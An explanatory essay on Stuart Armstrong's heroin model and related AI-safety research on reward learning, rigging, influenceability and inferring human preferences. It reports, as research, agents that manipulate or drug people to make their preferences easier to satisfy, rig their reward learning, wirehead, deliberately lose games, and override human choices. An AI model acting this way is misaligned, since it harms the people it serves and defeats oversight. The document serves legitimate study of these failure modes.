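# Armstrong's heroin model: how an AI can push a person's preferences while its reward learning passes formal tests against manipulation

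## Learning a reward while acting on it: the child who asks a parent

The heroin model is a toy decision problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, posted it in September 2016. In it, an AI treats a person's preferences as a fixed fact, learns to predict the person accurately, and concludes that it should force heroin on them. Armstrong developed the model during a longer effort to work out when an AI that learns what people want can also influence what it learns.

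A *reward function*, often called a "utility function", is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which an agent (any system that chooses actions) tries to make as high as possible. Writing such a rule by hand is hard. *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter when the wish was granted literally. *Reward learning* tries to avoid this difficulty by having the agent work out from evidence, usually human behaviour, which reward function it should pursue.

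Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that scores best. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Given recordings of human driving, an IRL system looks for a reward function under which driving like that would be the best thing to do. It needs a *human model*, an assumption about how preferences turn into behaviour, for instance that the driver is rational. A driver who brakes late may like braking late or may be inattentive, and the recording alone isn't enough to tell which.

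Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues turned the idea into a two-player game in 2016, called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). The AI acts to maximise a reward function that only the person knows, so it has a reason to watch the person and ask questions. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley works on a version called the "assistance game", which the blog essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains for lay readers.

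### Why an agent would steer the answer

Engineers often fit a reward function first and have an agent optimise it later. Armstrong worries about an agent that learns its reward function while optimising it. Its actions affect the evidence it will see, that evidence determines which reward function it learns, and some reward functions are easier to score well on than others. *Reward function learning*, a two-part post Armstrong wrote in April 2018, compares combining the two steps to replacing a read-only list of what is right with one the agent can write on. This change is easy to miss, because a read-only list may become writable in practice once the agent is capable enough.

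Three years earlier, Armstrong (2015) had worked through a small case in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. He imagines an agent that gives even odds to two reward functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and beforehand it can ask which reward function is correct. Suppose it has already deduced that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one, and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps its even odds, and causing three deaths scores half of 3, or 1.5, so it stays quiet. If cake had been the easier option, the agent would have schemed to get the answer confirmed.

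As a remedy, Armstrong proposed a rule he called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change, on average, the probability the agent gives to any reward function being the correct one. Ordinary evidence already works this way, because someone who can predict which way their opinion will move should already have moved it. An agent that obeys the rule can still learn a great deal from asking, as long as it cannot predict which way the answer will shift its beliefs.

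### One question, two parents

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this idea and adds a stricter version. Its running example is a child choosing a career. The banker reward function, R_B, always gives 10 and the doctor reward function, R_D, always gives 1, a simple way to represent banking as the easier career to succeed in. The child takes one action, M (ask the mother) or F (ask the father), and hears one answer, B or D, which determines which reward function the child learns.

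An environment determines what the agent observes in response to its actions. The four possible environments here are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is what the mother would say if asked, the second is what the father would say, and B and D stand for banker and doctor. The child begins with a prior, ξ, which assigns a probability to each environment. The learning process, ρ, takes a history h (what the child did and heard) and returns probabilities for the reward functions. Here it gives R_B probability 1 after "banker" and R_D probability 1 after "doctor".

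Since reward functions only assign numbers, one can average them. Write e(h) for the average after a complete history, with each reward function weighted by its probability:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

Let π be a policy, the agent's plan for choosing actions. The process is *unriggable* for the prior ξ if, from any point h_m that the agent may have reached, the sum

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · e(h)

comes out the same for every policy π. In words, no choice of actions changes the expected reward function that the agent will arrive at. If some choice does change it, the process is *riggable*.

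The stricter condition concerns where the reward function comes from. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule η, giving probabilities for reward functions from the environment w alone, such that for every reward function R and every complete history h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_w P(R | w, η) · P(w | h, ξ)

The reward function then depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change, and the history is only evidence about those facts. Otherwise the process is *influenceable*.

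Whether the child's process passes the formal tests depends entirely on the prior. Suppose the child is sure that the parents agree, with even odds on BB and DD. The rule η assigns the banker reward in BB and the doctor reward in DD. Asking either parent reveals which environment the child is in, and the process is uninfluenceable.

Now suppose the parents' answers are independent, with probability 1/4 on each environment. Whichever parent the child asks, either answer is equally likely and the expected reward function is (R_B + R_D)/2, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. Suppose a suitable η exists. After the mother says "banker", BB and BD remain, equally likely, and the process returns R_B with certainty, so η must give R_B probability 1 in both. After the father says "doctor", BD and DD remain and the process returns R_D with certainty, so η must give R_D probability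 1 in BD too. No η can do both, so in BD there is no fact about the right career until the child has picked a parent.

If the child is certain that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, BD has probability 1. Asking her yields R_B and asking him yields R_D, so the process is riggable. As Armstrong and colleagues remark, this is not really learning, because the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask.

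Rigging can lead the agent to choose an action that scores worse under every reward function it might end up with. Suppose that asking the mother loses the agent 1 point under both reward functions. The agent scores itself by whichever reward function it ends up with, so asking the mother brings 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father brings 1. It therefore asks the mother, to end up with the banker reward function and its higher scores. But asking the father would have scored better under both the banker reward function (10 against 9) and the doctor reward function (1 against 0).

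Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions produces the sacrifice, though the process might not produce it without that relabelling.

They also trained agents on a small grid by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, with 1,000 runs for each prior. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Reaching a pile of money adds 10 under the banker reward function, and reaching a stethoscope adds 1 under the doctor one. An agent that has asked neither parent weighs the two functions equally. When the mother was certain to say banker and the father doctor, the agent walked over to the mother for an answer it could already predict. It scored 9.5 under the banker reward function, but would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents were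 certain to say doctor, the agent asked neither and took the money. This was worth 4.9 under its equal weighting, but −0.1 under the doctor reward function, the only one either parent would have named.

### Why unriggable is not enough

An unriggable process that the agent can still influence can lead to worse behaviour than in the seemingly harmless example of the parents with independent answers. In another example from the paper, an agent is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, it plays white and earns 1 if white wins; if tails, it plays black and earns 1 if black wins. Before the toss, it can invert its reward function without changing which side it plays. The chance of ending up with the reward function that favours white is 1/2 whether or not it inverts, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent inverts its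 reward function and then loses on purpose.

Armstrong had already found this problem in the 2015 paper, where a reliable source is going to tell the cake-or-death agent that the correct option is whichever one is harder to produce. Nothing in the set-up favours cake over death, so the odds stay even and the agent obeys conservation of expected ethics. It still avoids asking, because its expected utility is 1.5 without the information and 1 with it. Armstrong strengthened the rule by requiring it to hold conditional on every fact, but admitted that this might be too strong to be useful. *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough*, from June 2016, describes a worse case, in which a robot works out what people are about to answer and rewires them to say the opposite. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, the rewiring leaves them equally likely, so the robot also obeys the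 original rule.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. When actions only supply evidence about a fixed fact, averaging over the evidence that might turn up gives back the starting expectation, whatever the policy. The converse holds only if the set of environments is rich enough. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one, possibly on a different set of environments, in which the agent sees the same observations with the same probabilities and has the same expected reward function after every history. The full set of deterministic environments, in which any sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, is always rich enough. Restricting attention to these environments loses less than one might think, because *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) shows that over a finite number of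 turns, all the chance in an environment can be moved into its starting state without any agent being able to tell.

I would not take too much comfort from the theorem. For the child with independent parents, the original four environments suffice, but the correct reward function in BB becomes (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D, with the mirror image in DD and an even blend in the two mixed cases. Averaging BB with BD gives R_B, as it should, but it is hard to see the formula for BB as anybody's view of what a child should do with their life. For the chess agent, the enlarged set has to contain environments where the coin lands heads if the agent leaves its reward alone and tails if it inverts it. Armstrong concedes in *Learning and manipulating learning*, his companion post to the paper, that the theorem may require "impossible" environments. Because the original learning process and its uninfluenceable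 counterpart have the same expected reward function, they also have the same best policy, so an uninfluenceable version of the chess agent would throw the game too.

A more practical difference appears when the agent gets extra information. The child's process is unriggable exactly when BD and DB are equally likely. If the child overhears the mother praising banks, they are no longer equally likely, and the choice of parent starts to matter. The second part of *Reward function learning* illustrates this with a robot that can take orders from an adult or from an infant who answers at random. When the correct reward function is a fact about the environment, the agent just learns more about that fact from extra information.

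The same post warns that an uninfluenceable process need not be a good one. "Learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is a reward function that never changes. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* described an agent whose reward function is fixed, with certainty, as how much its human teacher smiles. The agent can't alter that reward function, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Both conditions restrict how an agent gets its reward function, but not what it may do to people afterwards.

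### The order of the ideas

The heroin model came before these formal definitions, though it looks like a counterexample designed for them. In 2016 Armstrong had conservation of expected ethics and a growing list of its failures. On 15 September that year, Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that a CIRL agent could end up manipulating the person it was learning from. In the comments, Jessica Taylor objected that CIRL treats the true utility function as a historical fact. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, held that the bias cannot arise if the person's values are fixed before the agent's first action, and wrote that he could not construct a Bayesian agent that behaved as Armstrong feared. About a week after his original piece, Armstrong posted *Heroin model*, in which the AI does treat preferences as an unchangeable fact, and explained that a conversation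 with Taylor had shown him people were missing his point.

By June 2017, Armstrong was formalising the problem with Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau, as *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* records. *Uninfluenceable agents* gave an early definition, in which the reward function depends only on the environment's starting state. A commenter replied that IRL and CIRL satisfy this definition by construction. Armstrong answered that CIRL was unbiased in principle but not in practice.

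The 2018 posts replaced the term "biasable" with "riggable" and linked rigging to wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its reward instead of doing its task. *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, from May 2018, describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a secret password. If the bot can only ask for the password, it learns who knows it. But if it can send any message, it earns the most reward by telling everyone the password and then letting them in.

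The 2020 paper, which Armstrong wrote with Leike, Orseau and Shane Legg, gave the two conditions the form set out above. According to the paper, they are hard to meet, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. It proposes a counterfactual solution, in which the agent learns from what would have happened under a default policy.

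## The heroin model: better predictions, worse decision

Armstrong built the heroin model to answer Christiano and Taylor, who had objected to his CIRL post. In a comment to Armstrong, Christiano described an AI that can make a person say they like death, and whose human model treats whatever people say about their wishes as true. He argued that the AI could learn from the statement only if it missed that its own action had caused it, but then it would have no reason to try to elicit the statement. Christiano could find no case where the AI would both try to elicit the statement and learn from it, however wrong its human model was.

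Taylor offered a worked example. An AI assigns a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, which is worth 5 to them if they do and −5 if they don't. It assumes that the person will report correctly whether they like heroin 80% of the time, whether or not they are on it. Giving heroin then has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, against 0 for not giving it, and the AI learns the same amount either way, so it doesn't give the heroin. It also predicts a 56% chance that a person on heroin would say they dislike it, which Taylor noted is wrong.

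Armstrong had in mind an AI that correctly predicts what heroin would do to the person and explains the result with a conditional preference: this person likes heroin if someone has forced it on them. Taylor suspected that such an AI must be using two inconsistent models, one to predict behaviour and one to interpret it, and pointed out that nobody had proposed learning human values that way. Armstrong denied that the models were inconsistent. He had already given Christiano the example of a person who says at gunpoint that they are perfectly happy. An AI that assumes people are rational can keep that assumption by concluding that people really like being threatened with guns.

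*Heroin model*, which appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong on 22 September, works this reply out in numbers.

### Two actions, five responses

The AI can either force heroin on a person or refrain. The person then strongly seeks heroin, seeks it, stays indifferent, avoids it or strongly avoids it. These responses have almost no value in themselves and matter only as evidence of what the person wants. The person will strongly seek heroin if the AI forces it on them, and will moderately avoid it otherwise.

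Five simple utility functions correspond to the five responses: U(++), U(+), U(0), U(−) and U(−−). Each gives forcing heroin a score from 2 down to −2, according to how much the person likes heroin, and gives refraining the negative of that score. Armstrong adds *compound utilities*, which assign the person one preference if the AI forces heroin and another if it does not. Under U(++,−), for example, the person strongly likes heroin if the AI has forced it on them and mildly dislikes it if not. Five preferences for each branch make 25 pairs, but five of these repeat a simple utility, since U(+,+) is the same as U(+), so 20 are new.

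The human model is the simplest available: the person is rational, so their response on each branch matches their preference on that branch.

| Utility | Score for forcing | Score for refraining | Response if forced | Response if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(++) | 2 | −2 | strongly seek | strongly seek |
| U(−) | −1 | 1 | avoid | avoid |
| U(−−) | −2 | 2 | strongly avoid | strongly avoid |
| U(++,−) | 2 | 1 | strongly seek | avoid |

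Armstrong starts the AI off with sensible beliefs. Simple utilities are likelier than compound ones, and the AI has a rough idea that people think heroin is bad, so U(−) and U(−−) get a probability of 0.45 each. The other 23 utilities share the remaining 0.1. The worst case would be for all of that 0.1 to belong to U(++), and then the expected scores would be

forcing: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

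refraining: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

Any other split of the 0.1 favours refraining even more. Forcing heroin on the person therefore scores below −1.15 and refraining scores above 1.15, so the AI leaves the person alone.

### What the AI concludes from the truth

Now suppose the AI learns how people really behave before it acts, including both of the responses above. The assumption of rationality then rules out U(−), because someone with that utility would keep avoiding heroin after a forced dose. It also rules out U(++), because someone with that utility would have looked for heroin without the AI's help. Only U(++,−) predicts both responses, so its probability rises to 1, however small it was before. Forcing now scores 2 and refraining scores 1, so the AI forces heroin on the person.

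The AI's decision gets worse because it learns the fact about addiction. If it learned only that people avoid heroin when left alone, U(−) would keep most of the probability and the AI would still refrain. If it learned only that people crave heroin after a forced dose, forcing would score 2, the maximum, under every remaining utility, so refraining could at best tie.

The AI in this example escapes Christiano's dilemma. It correctly predicts that its action will cause the craving, and it isn't trying to change its own beliefs, which are already settled. It treats the person's utility as a fixed fact and picks the action that scores higher under that utility.

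More observation would not help, because any behaviour is compatible with perfect rationality if the AI accepts a complicated enough utility. Armstrong and Mindermann later formalised the general point in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017). In a comment on the heroin post, Armstrong said that the impossibility of deriving what people want from what they did is related to the rule that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is".

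According to Armstrong, the AI has the wrong human model. In the correct one, forced heroin overwrites what the person wanted, so they will crave it afterwards whatever their utility was. The craving then says nothing about their utility, and the only informative fact is that they avoid heroin when left alone. The post does not carry this through to a decision, but its prior is enough to do so. Five utilities predict avoidance on that branch: U(−), which started at 0.45, and four compound ones, which together had at most 0.1. U(−) therefore ends up with a probability of at least 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Even if the rest all went to U(++,−), forcing would score only

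(0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2) / 0.55 ≈ −0.45

while refraining scores 1 under all five. Both versions of the AI have the same prior and know the same facts about behaviour. They make opposite decisions because of a single assumption about what a forced dose does to people.

### Testing the model against the formal conditions

The following check is not Armstrong's own. Let the environment be the pair of responses (x, y), where x is what the person does if the AI forces heroin and y is what they do if it refrains. There are 25 such environments. Under the assumption that the person is rational, each one fixes one utility, so the rule η that the definition asks for is simply

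P(U(x,y) | (x,y), η) = 1

The AI sees the first response if it forces heroin on the person and the second if it refrains, but neither action changes which pair of responses is the true one. The learning process is therefore uninfluenceable, and so also unriggable, for both the ignorant AI and the informed one.

We can easily build a riggable version of this process. A second AI ignores compound utilities and infers the reward function from the person's final behaviour, adopting U(++) if the person ends up strongly seeking heroin and U(−) if they end up avoiding it. Once this AI knows how people respond, it can choose which function it will get, like the child who knows what each parent will say. Forcing heroin leads it to adopt U(++), which scores forcing at 2, while refraining leads it to adopt U(−), which scores refraining at 1. Because 2 is the higher score, this AI also forces heroin.

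In any environment (x, y), both AIs score forcing by the strength of x and refraining by the strength of y with its sign reversed. They therefore act alike in all 25 environments and under any prior, and nobody could tell them apart by watching what they do. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote to their 2020 paper that the combined reward function an agent maximises does not reveal whether its learning process is riggable. They write that the paper is about whether a learning process is bad, not whether the resulting behaviour is.

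Rigging sometimes makes an agent's behavior contradict its own reward function. A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, imagined an agent whose designers made sure that asking a person about heroin always scores higher than giving it unasked. If the agent gives the heroin, it will see the person's ecstasy and adopt a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. It gives the heroin without asking, although asking would have scored higher under the function it ends up with. The AI in the heroin model never contradicts itself like this, because forcing heroin on the person is the best action under the one utility it believes in.

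Armstrong had much the same argument in 2020 with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah pointed out that a CIRL game contains a true reward function by construction, so an agent that plays it optimally cannot rig what it learns. He described rigging as the part of an AI that chooses actions tricking the part that estimates preferences. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong replied that no trick is needed. Both parts can learn that people refuse heroin beforehand and ask for it afterwards, and both can settle on a compound reward that explains this and makes forcing heroin the best action. Shah accepted that this was a problem but classed it as a bad compound reward, since his claim had only been about rigging. That seems right, and it also settles the dispute of 2016. Christiano and Taylor were correct that a Bayesian agent learning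 about fixed values does not bias its learning, but such an agent can still drug people.

Koen Holtman, whose comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* described the agent that values its teacher's smiles, judged the conditions more harshly. He considered them worth having but thought this line of mathematics was probably a dead end, because it allows a powerful optimiser to earn its reward by acting on the teacher's mind. He wanted models that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) develops a different kind of safeguard, in which an agent works out the best action for a deliberately altered model of the world and then takes that action in the real one. His smiling example is consistent with Armstrong's point and broadens it in one respect, since the smiling agent can go wrong without any human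 model, while the heroin model needs a mistaken one.

### Where the 2 and the 1 come from

Taylor's reply to the heroin model was more damaging, because it pointed out that the person never decides whether the AI forces heroin on them, so their behaviour carries no information about how they would compare the two branches. Subtracting 1,000 from any compound utility's score on the forced branch would not change how a rational person with that utility behaves, but the AI would now refrain from forcing heroin on them. In Armstrong's example, forcing scores 2 and refraining scores 1, so subtracting any constant above 1 from the score for forcing reverses the decision. Which of these utilities the AI learns depends on its prior, and Taylor concluded that the model does not define what the AI will do.

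Armstrong answered that comparing utility functions always requires a way to put them on a common scale, and that the same method might work for the branches of a compound utility. Taylor suggested a method that uses an event X, which happens whenever the AI gives heroin and which the person could help cause or prevent. Someone who actually scored the heroin branch higher would try to make X happen. If the person doesn't try to cause or prevent X, the AI should treat the two branches as equally good, which leaves it no incentive to affect X. In the heroin model, this means that c = 1 and the options tie. The tie removes the AI's reason to force heroin, but it wouldn't deter the AI if forcing were slightly more convenient.

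Armstrong said he had first thought of the scores as reward signals whose size the AI estimates from behaviour, so a frantic search for heroin indicates a high reward on that branch. Taylor asked why it shouldn't indicate a very low reward for going without heroin, and Armstrong agreed that this was a good point.

They also disagreed about whether the AI makes the person's preferences "easier to satisfy", in Armstrong's words. Taylor observed that addicts might want twice as much heroin as the AI can supply, which would make their preferences harder to satisfy. To Taylor, the phrase suggested an AI that makes people want things that are already true, such as the speed of light being above 100 metres per second. Armstrong thought the AI would eventually make the person's preferences easier to satisfy. Once the person was addicted, it could offer them heroin for saying that their true reward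 function is whatever is convenient for the AI, and then treat the answer as a rational person's honest report. Taylor expected a precise version of that argument to fail too, because of the same missing constant.

A commenter on LessWrong raised a similar objection by imagining a drug whose only effect is to cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. Nobody gains from a first dose, but anyone who has had one is right to want more. For example, never taking the drug might be worth 1, getting more after a first dose 0, and going without after a first dose −4. A rational person with these values avoids the drug at first and seeks it desperately after a forced dose, exactly like the person in the heroin model, but the forced dose makes them worse off. In Armstrong's numbers, this is U(++,−) with 2 subtracted from the forced branch.

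These two objections limit what the model proves. Armstrong blamed the bad decision on the assumption that the person is rational, but the drug example shows that the decision can be bad even when the assumption is true. The bad decision also requires the scoring rule, which gives the AI a high score for causing a strong craving. The model still shows that the AI's accurate knowledge of behaviour does not protect the person. Whether the AI forces heroin on the person depends on a constant that it cannot learn by observing their responses.

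### The same problem in a full CIRL game

Armstrong returned to the constants in 2018, when he rebuilt the example inside a CIRL game. The robot can open with a manipulative action, such as a trick, a drug, brain surgery or effective propaganda. It can predict that the person will pursue reward function B from then on if it does this, and otherwise will pursue reward function A, which is what they actually want.

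In the standard game, a reward depends only on the current state and the current actions, so no single reward function fits a person whose aims depend on the robot's first move. The robot in effect chooses between A and B, and will choose the easier one. If rewards may depend on the whole history, the function "B after manipulation, A otherwise" does fit. The robot can then learn this function as a fixed fact, and is technically free of bias. Armstrong objected that the function is still the wrong one, and that in practice the robot still selects whichever branch gives it more reward. Building on Taylor's point, he added that one can stretch the scores on either branch as well as shift them without changing how the person behaves.

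One possible remedy was to use this freedom to set the constants so that both branches are worth the same and the robot gains nothing by manipulating. But the robot must first recognise which reward functions are compound, and that depends on which functions are treated as basic. If the basic functions are "B after manipulation, A otherwise" and "A after manipulation, B otherwise", then plain A is a compound of the two. A preference for simple functions might solve this, but Armstrong was not sure that it would, because a creature that only wants its opioid receptors stimulated is much simpler than a human being.

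Unlike the person in the heroin model, the person in a CIRL game can speak up before the robot acts. To do so, they would have to know what the robot might do to them and have some way of expressing a preference about it. In the 2020 exchange with Shah, Armstrong granted that CIRL is slightly safer than IRL because a person can say "don't give me heroin". But he thought this would make little difference with a superintelligent AI, which could predict when people would say so.

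### Socks and strawberries

Another LessWrong commenter found the result rather trivial, since replacing a person with something easier to satisfy, such as a rock, naturally makes satisfying it easier. On this view, heroin swaps one person for another with different wishes, and rationality has nothing to do with it. The reply in the thread was that "heroin replaces the person's utility" and "the person has a compound utility about heroin" predict the same behaviour. Most people find the first description obviously better, but an AI cannot tell this from behaviour alone.

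Someone in the same thread replaced the heroin with a sock. An AI gives one sock to a person who had shown no interest in socks, and the person then goes looking for a second. This can be formally the same as the heroin case, but nobody would object to it. The example rules out fixing the problem by forbidding the AI from ever acting on compound utilities. Hunger rules this out too, as Armstrong pointed out in his reply to Shah, because people want food when they are hungry and not when they are full, and an AI that serves them should take account of both.

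His hardest example in that reply is a person who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. It seems fine for an AI to talk this person into trying some, and it would be wrong for the AI to prevent them from ever changing their tastes. But it doesn't seem fine for the AI to talk someone into trying heroin. The AI can't easily rely on the difference between arguing and forcing, because the two may be almost the same for a sufficiently powerful AI. Armstrong answers that people have to build their own judgement of the two cases into the assumptions the AI uses to decide what behaviour is evidence of.

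## Feast or heroin: which behaviour counts as evidence

Armstrong explained the heroin model by saying that the AI had the wrong human model. In a follow-up, he treated the human model as something else to infer. He modelled a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which maps the reward function to behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce the person's actual behaviour.

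In the new example, an AI can secretly inject someone with heroin or leave them alone. The person chooses a massive feast if left alone and more heroin if injected. Armstrong considers two simple reward functions, pleasure and enjoyment. Pleasure assigns 1 to heroin and 1/3 to a feast. Enjoyment counts only pleasure that people commonly judge to be genuine, so it assigns 0 to heroin and 1/2 to a feast. He adds a compound utility, which he later calls a "twisted reward", that scores the person by pleasure if the AI has injected them and by enjoyment if it has not.

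The model also has two planners. The rational planner always picks whatever scores best on the person's reward function. The overridden planner does the same if the person is left alone, but after an injection it picks heroin regardless of the reward function.

| Planner | Reward function | Predicted choice if injected | Predicted choice if left alone | Fits? | AI's score for injecting | AI's score for refraining |
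|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rational | pleasure | heroin | heroin | no | | |
| rational | enjoyment | feast | feast | no | | |
| rational | twisted | heroin | feast | yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| overridden | pleasure | heroin | heroin | no | | |
| overridden | enjoyment | heroin | feast | yes | 0 | 1/2 |
| overridden | twisted | heroin | feast | yes | 1 | 1/2 |

An AI that believes the person has the twisted reward injects them, while an AI that believes they have the enjoyment reward and an overridden planner refrains. In the last row, the drug controls the person's behaviour and, by an odd coincidence, makes them do exactly what best satisfies their reward function.

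The three pairs that fit make identical predictions, so further observation never changes their relative odds. If the AI gives the twisted reward a total probability of q, injecting scores q on average and refraining scores 1/2. The AI therefore injects whenever q is above 1/2. Its choice also depends on Taylor's missing constant. If we subtract 0.6 from both pleasure scores, an injected person still prefers heroin to a feast, but injecting scores only 0.4 under the twisted reward, so the AI refrains.

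### Two measures of an overridden preference

Armstrong used the split to define what it means for an AI to override someone's preferences. His main measure is regret. For an AI action A and a reward function R, it is

V\*(R | A) − V^π(R | A)

where V^π is what the person's actual behaviour π earns after A, and V\* is what the best possible behaviour would earn. Under enjoyment, an injected person takes heroin and gets 0 when a feast would have given them 1/2, so the regret is 1/2. A person left alone has the feast and the regret is zero. One might object that the injection has made the person less rational and left their reward function alone. Armstrong replied that the two are related, because some other reward function fits the new behaviour better, and the AI has in effect forced the person to maximise that one.

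He also suggested checking whether behaviour still varies with the reward function. A merely incompetent person would act differently if they wanted different things, though still not very well, whereas someone whose preferences the AI has overridden would act the same whatever they wanted. The two measures give different results for the last row of the table. Regret is zero there because heroin is the best choice under the twisted reward, but the person would have chosen heroin under any reward function.

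Both measures need a planner and a reward function, and with the rational planner and the twisted reward, the injection is not a problem by either measure. Armstrong pointed out that one could even model people as opioid-maximisers whose rationality fails when nobody injects them. Such a person would have the pleasure reward and a planner that always picks the feast if left alone. This pair fits the behaviour as well as the others do, and it makes refraining from the injection the override, with a regret of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

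Armstrong acknowledges that regret also counts ordinary human error. If someone plays chess badly and the AI doesn't intervene, their regret is high, so by this definition the AI is overriding their preferences. He sees no clear way to separate "don't force people to act against their rewards" from "make sure people maximise their rewards". Armstrong and Mindermann add in a footnote that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

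Armstrong and Mindermann also show why an AI might override people even if it thinks the twisted reward very unlikely. Suppose the AI can choose which reward function to impose on a person. Imposing the one the person already has loses nothing if they are rational, and gains something if they are not, because the AI makes them better at pursuing it. The AI may do better still by imposing a reward function that is very easy to satisfy and hardly interferes with the original aim. The small chance that the twisted reward is correct then raises the AI's expected score with little loss elsewhere. They conclude that a robot trying to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible should take control away from that person.

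### Why the simplest explanation is no help

The same ambiguity arises with any behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour.

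The possible damage is large. For any plan the AI might follow, the plan's own value cancels out when its regret under R is added to its regret under −R, which is R with every sign reversed. The sum is V\*(R) + V\*(−R), the regret of the worst possible plan under R, so at least one of the two regrets is half of that or more. Both R and −R fit the person's behaviour with a suitable planner, so observation can't rule out the one with the larger regret.

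A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and give three degenerate pairs that fit any behaviour π:

- a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function, with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else;
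- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits gives π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. But once π is written down, each degenerate pair takes only a few extra lines of code, so all three are at most a small constant more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

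A similar trick works on the explanation we want the AI to find. If a sensible planner p and reward function R fit the behaviour, so does −R with a planner that flips the sign of its input before applying p. This adds only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the opposite. In the feast-or-heroin model, the three degenerate pairs are harmless because each scores injecting and refraining equally. But if we negate enjoyment, a feast scores −1/2 and heroin scores 0, so the AI injects heroin.

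Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture one step of the argument, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that a sensible explanation must contain a lot of detail about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also depend on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character "0". I find the conjecture plausible, but the sign-flipping result is damaging enough even if the conjecture is false.

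People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". In their example, a contestant at a spelling bee gets a word wrong, swears, calls themselves an idiot and blushes. An AI could take signs of embarrassment as evidence that a person failed to get what they wanted, but it should not conclude that its job is to minimise blushing.

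### Learning the biases from data

Rohin Shah, who argued with Armstrong about rigging in 2020, had already tested how few assumptions might be enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows two weeks for a paper and misses the deadline after several late nights. An AI that is wrong about the student's bias might infer that the student enjoys the late nights, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

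Shah and colleagues accept the impossibility result and look for extra assumptions that avoid it. They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either the AI knows the person's reward function on some tasks or the person is close to optimal. With known rewards, the AI trains a neural network to imitate the person's planning, then searches for the reward functions that best explain the remaining tasks. If it instead assumes the person is close to optimal, it first trains the network to plan optimally, then adjusts the planner and the reward functions together until they fit the person's behaviour.

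They tested both methods on simulated people in small grid worlds, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy planners. They then measured how much of the available reward an agent could earn using the inferred reward function. Learning with known rewards averaged 89.5%, and learning from near-optimality about 86%. The same kind of network averaged 67% when it assumed an optimal person and about 80% when it assumed a noisily rational one. Without initial training on optimal behaviour, the near-optimality method earned only 2.6%, roughly what one would expect from the impossibility result.

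Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed, because the neural network was a poor planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by skipping the planner and training a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples where the reward is known. This method matched or beat the known-rewards method in every condition of the same benchmark. It also taught a simulated robot arm to pick up and place objects, using gestures that only reached towards the goal.

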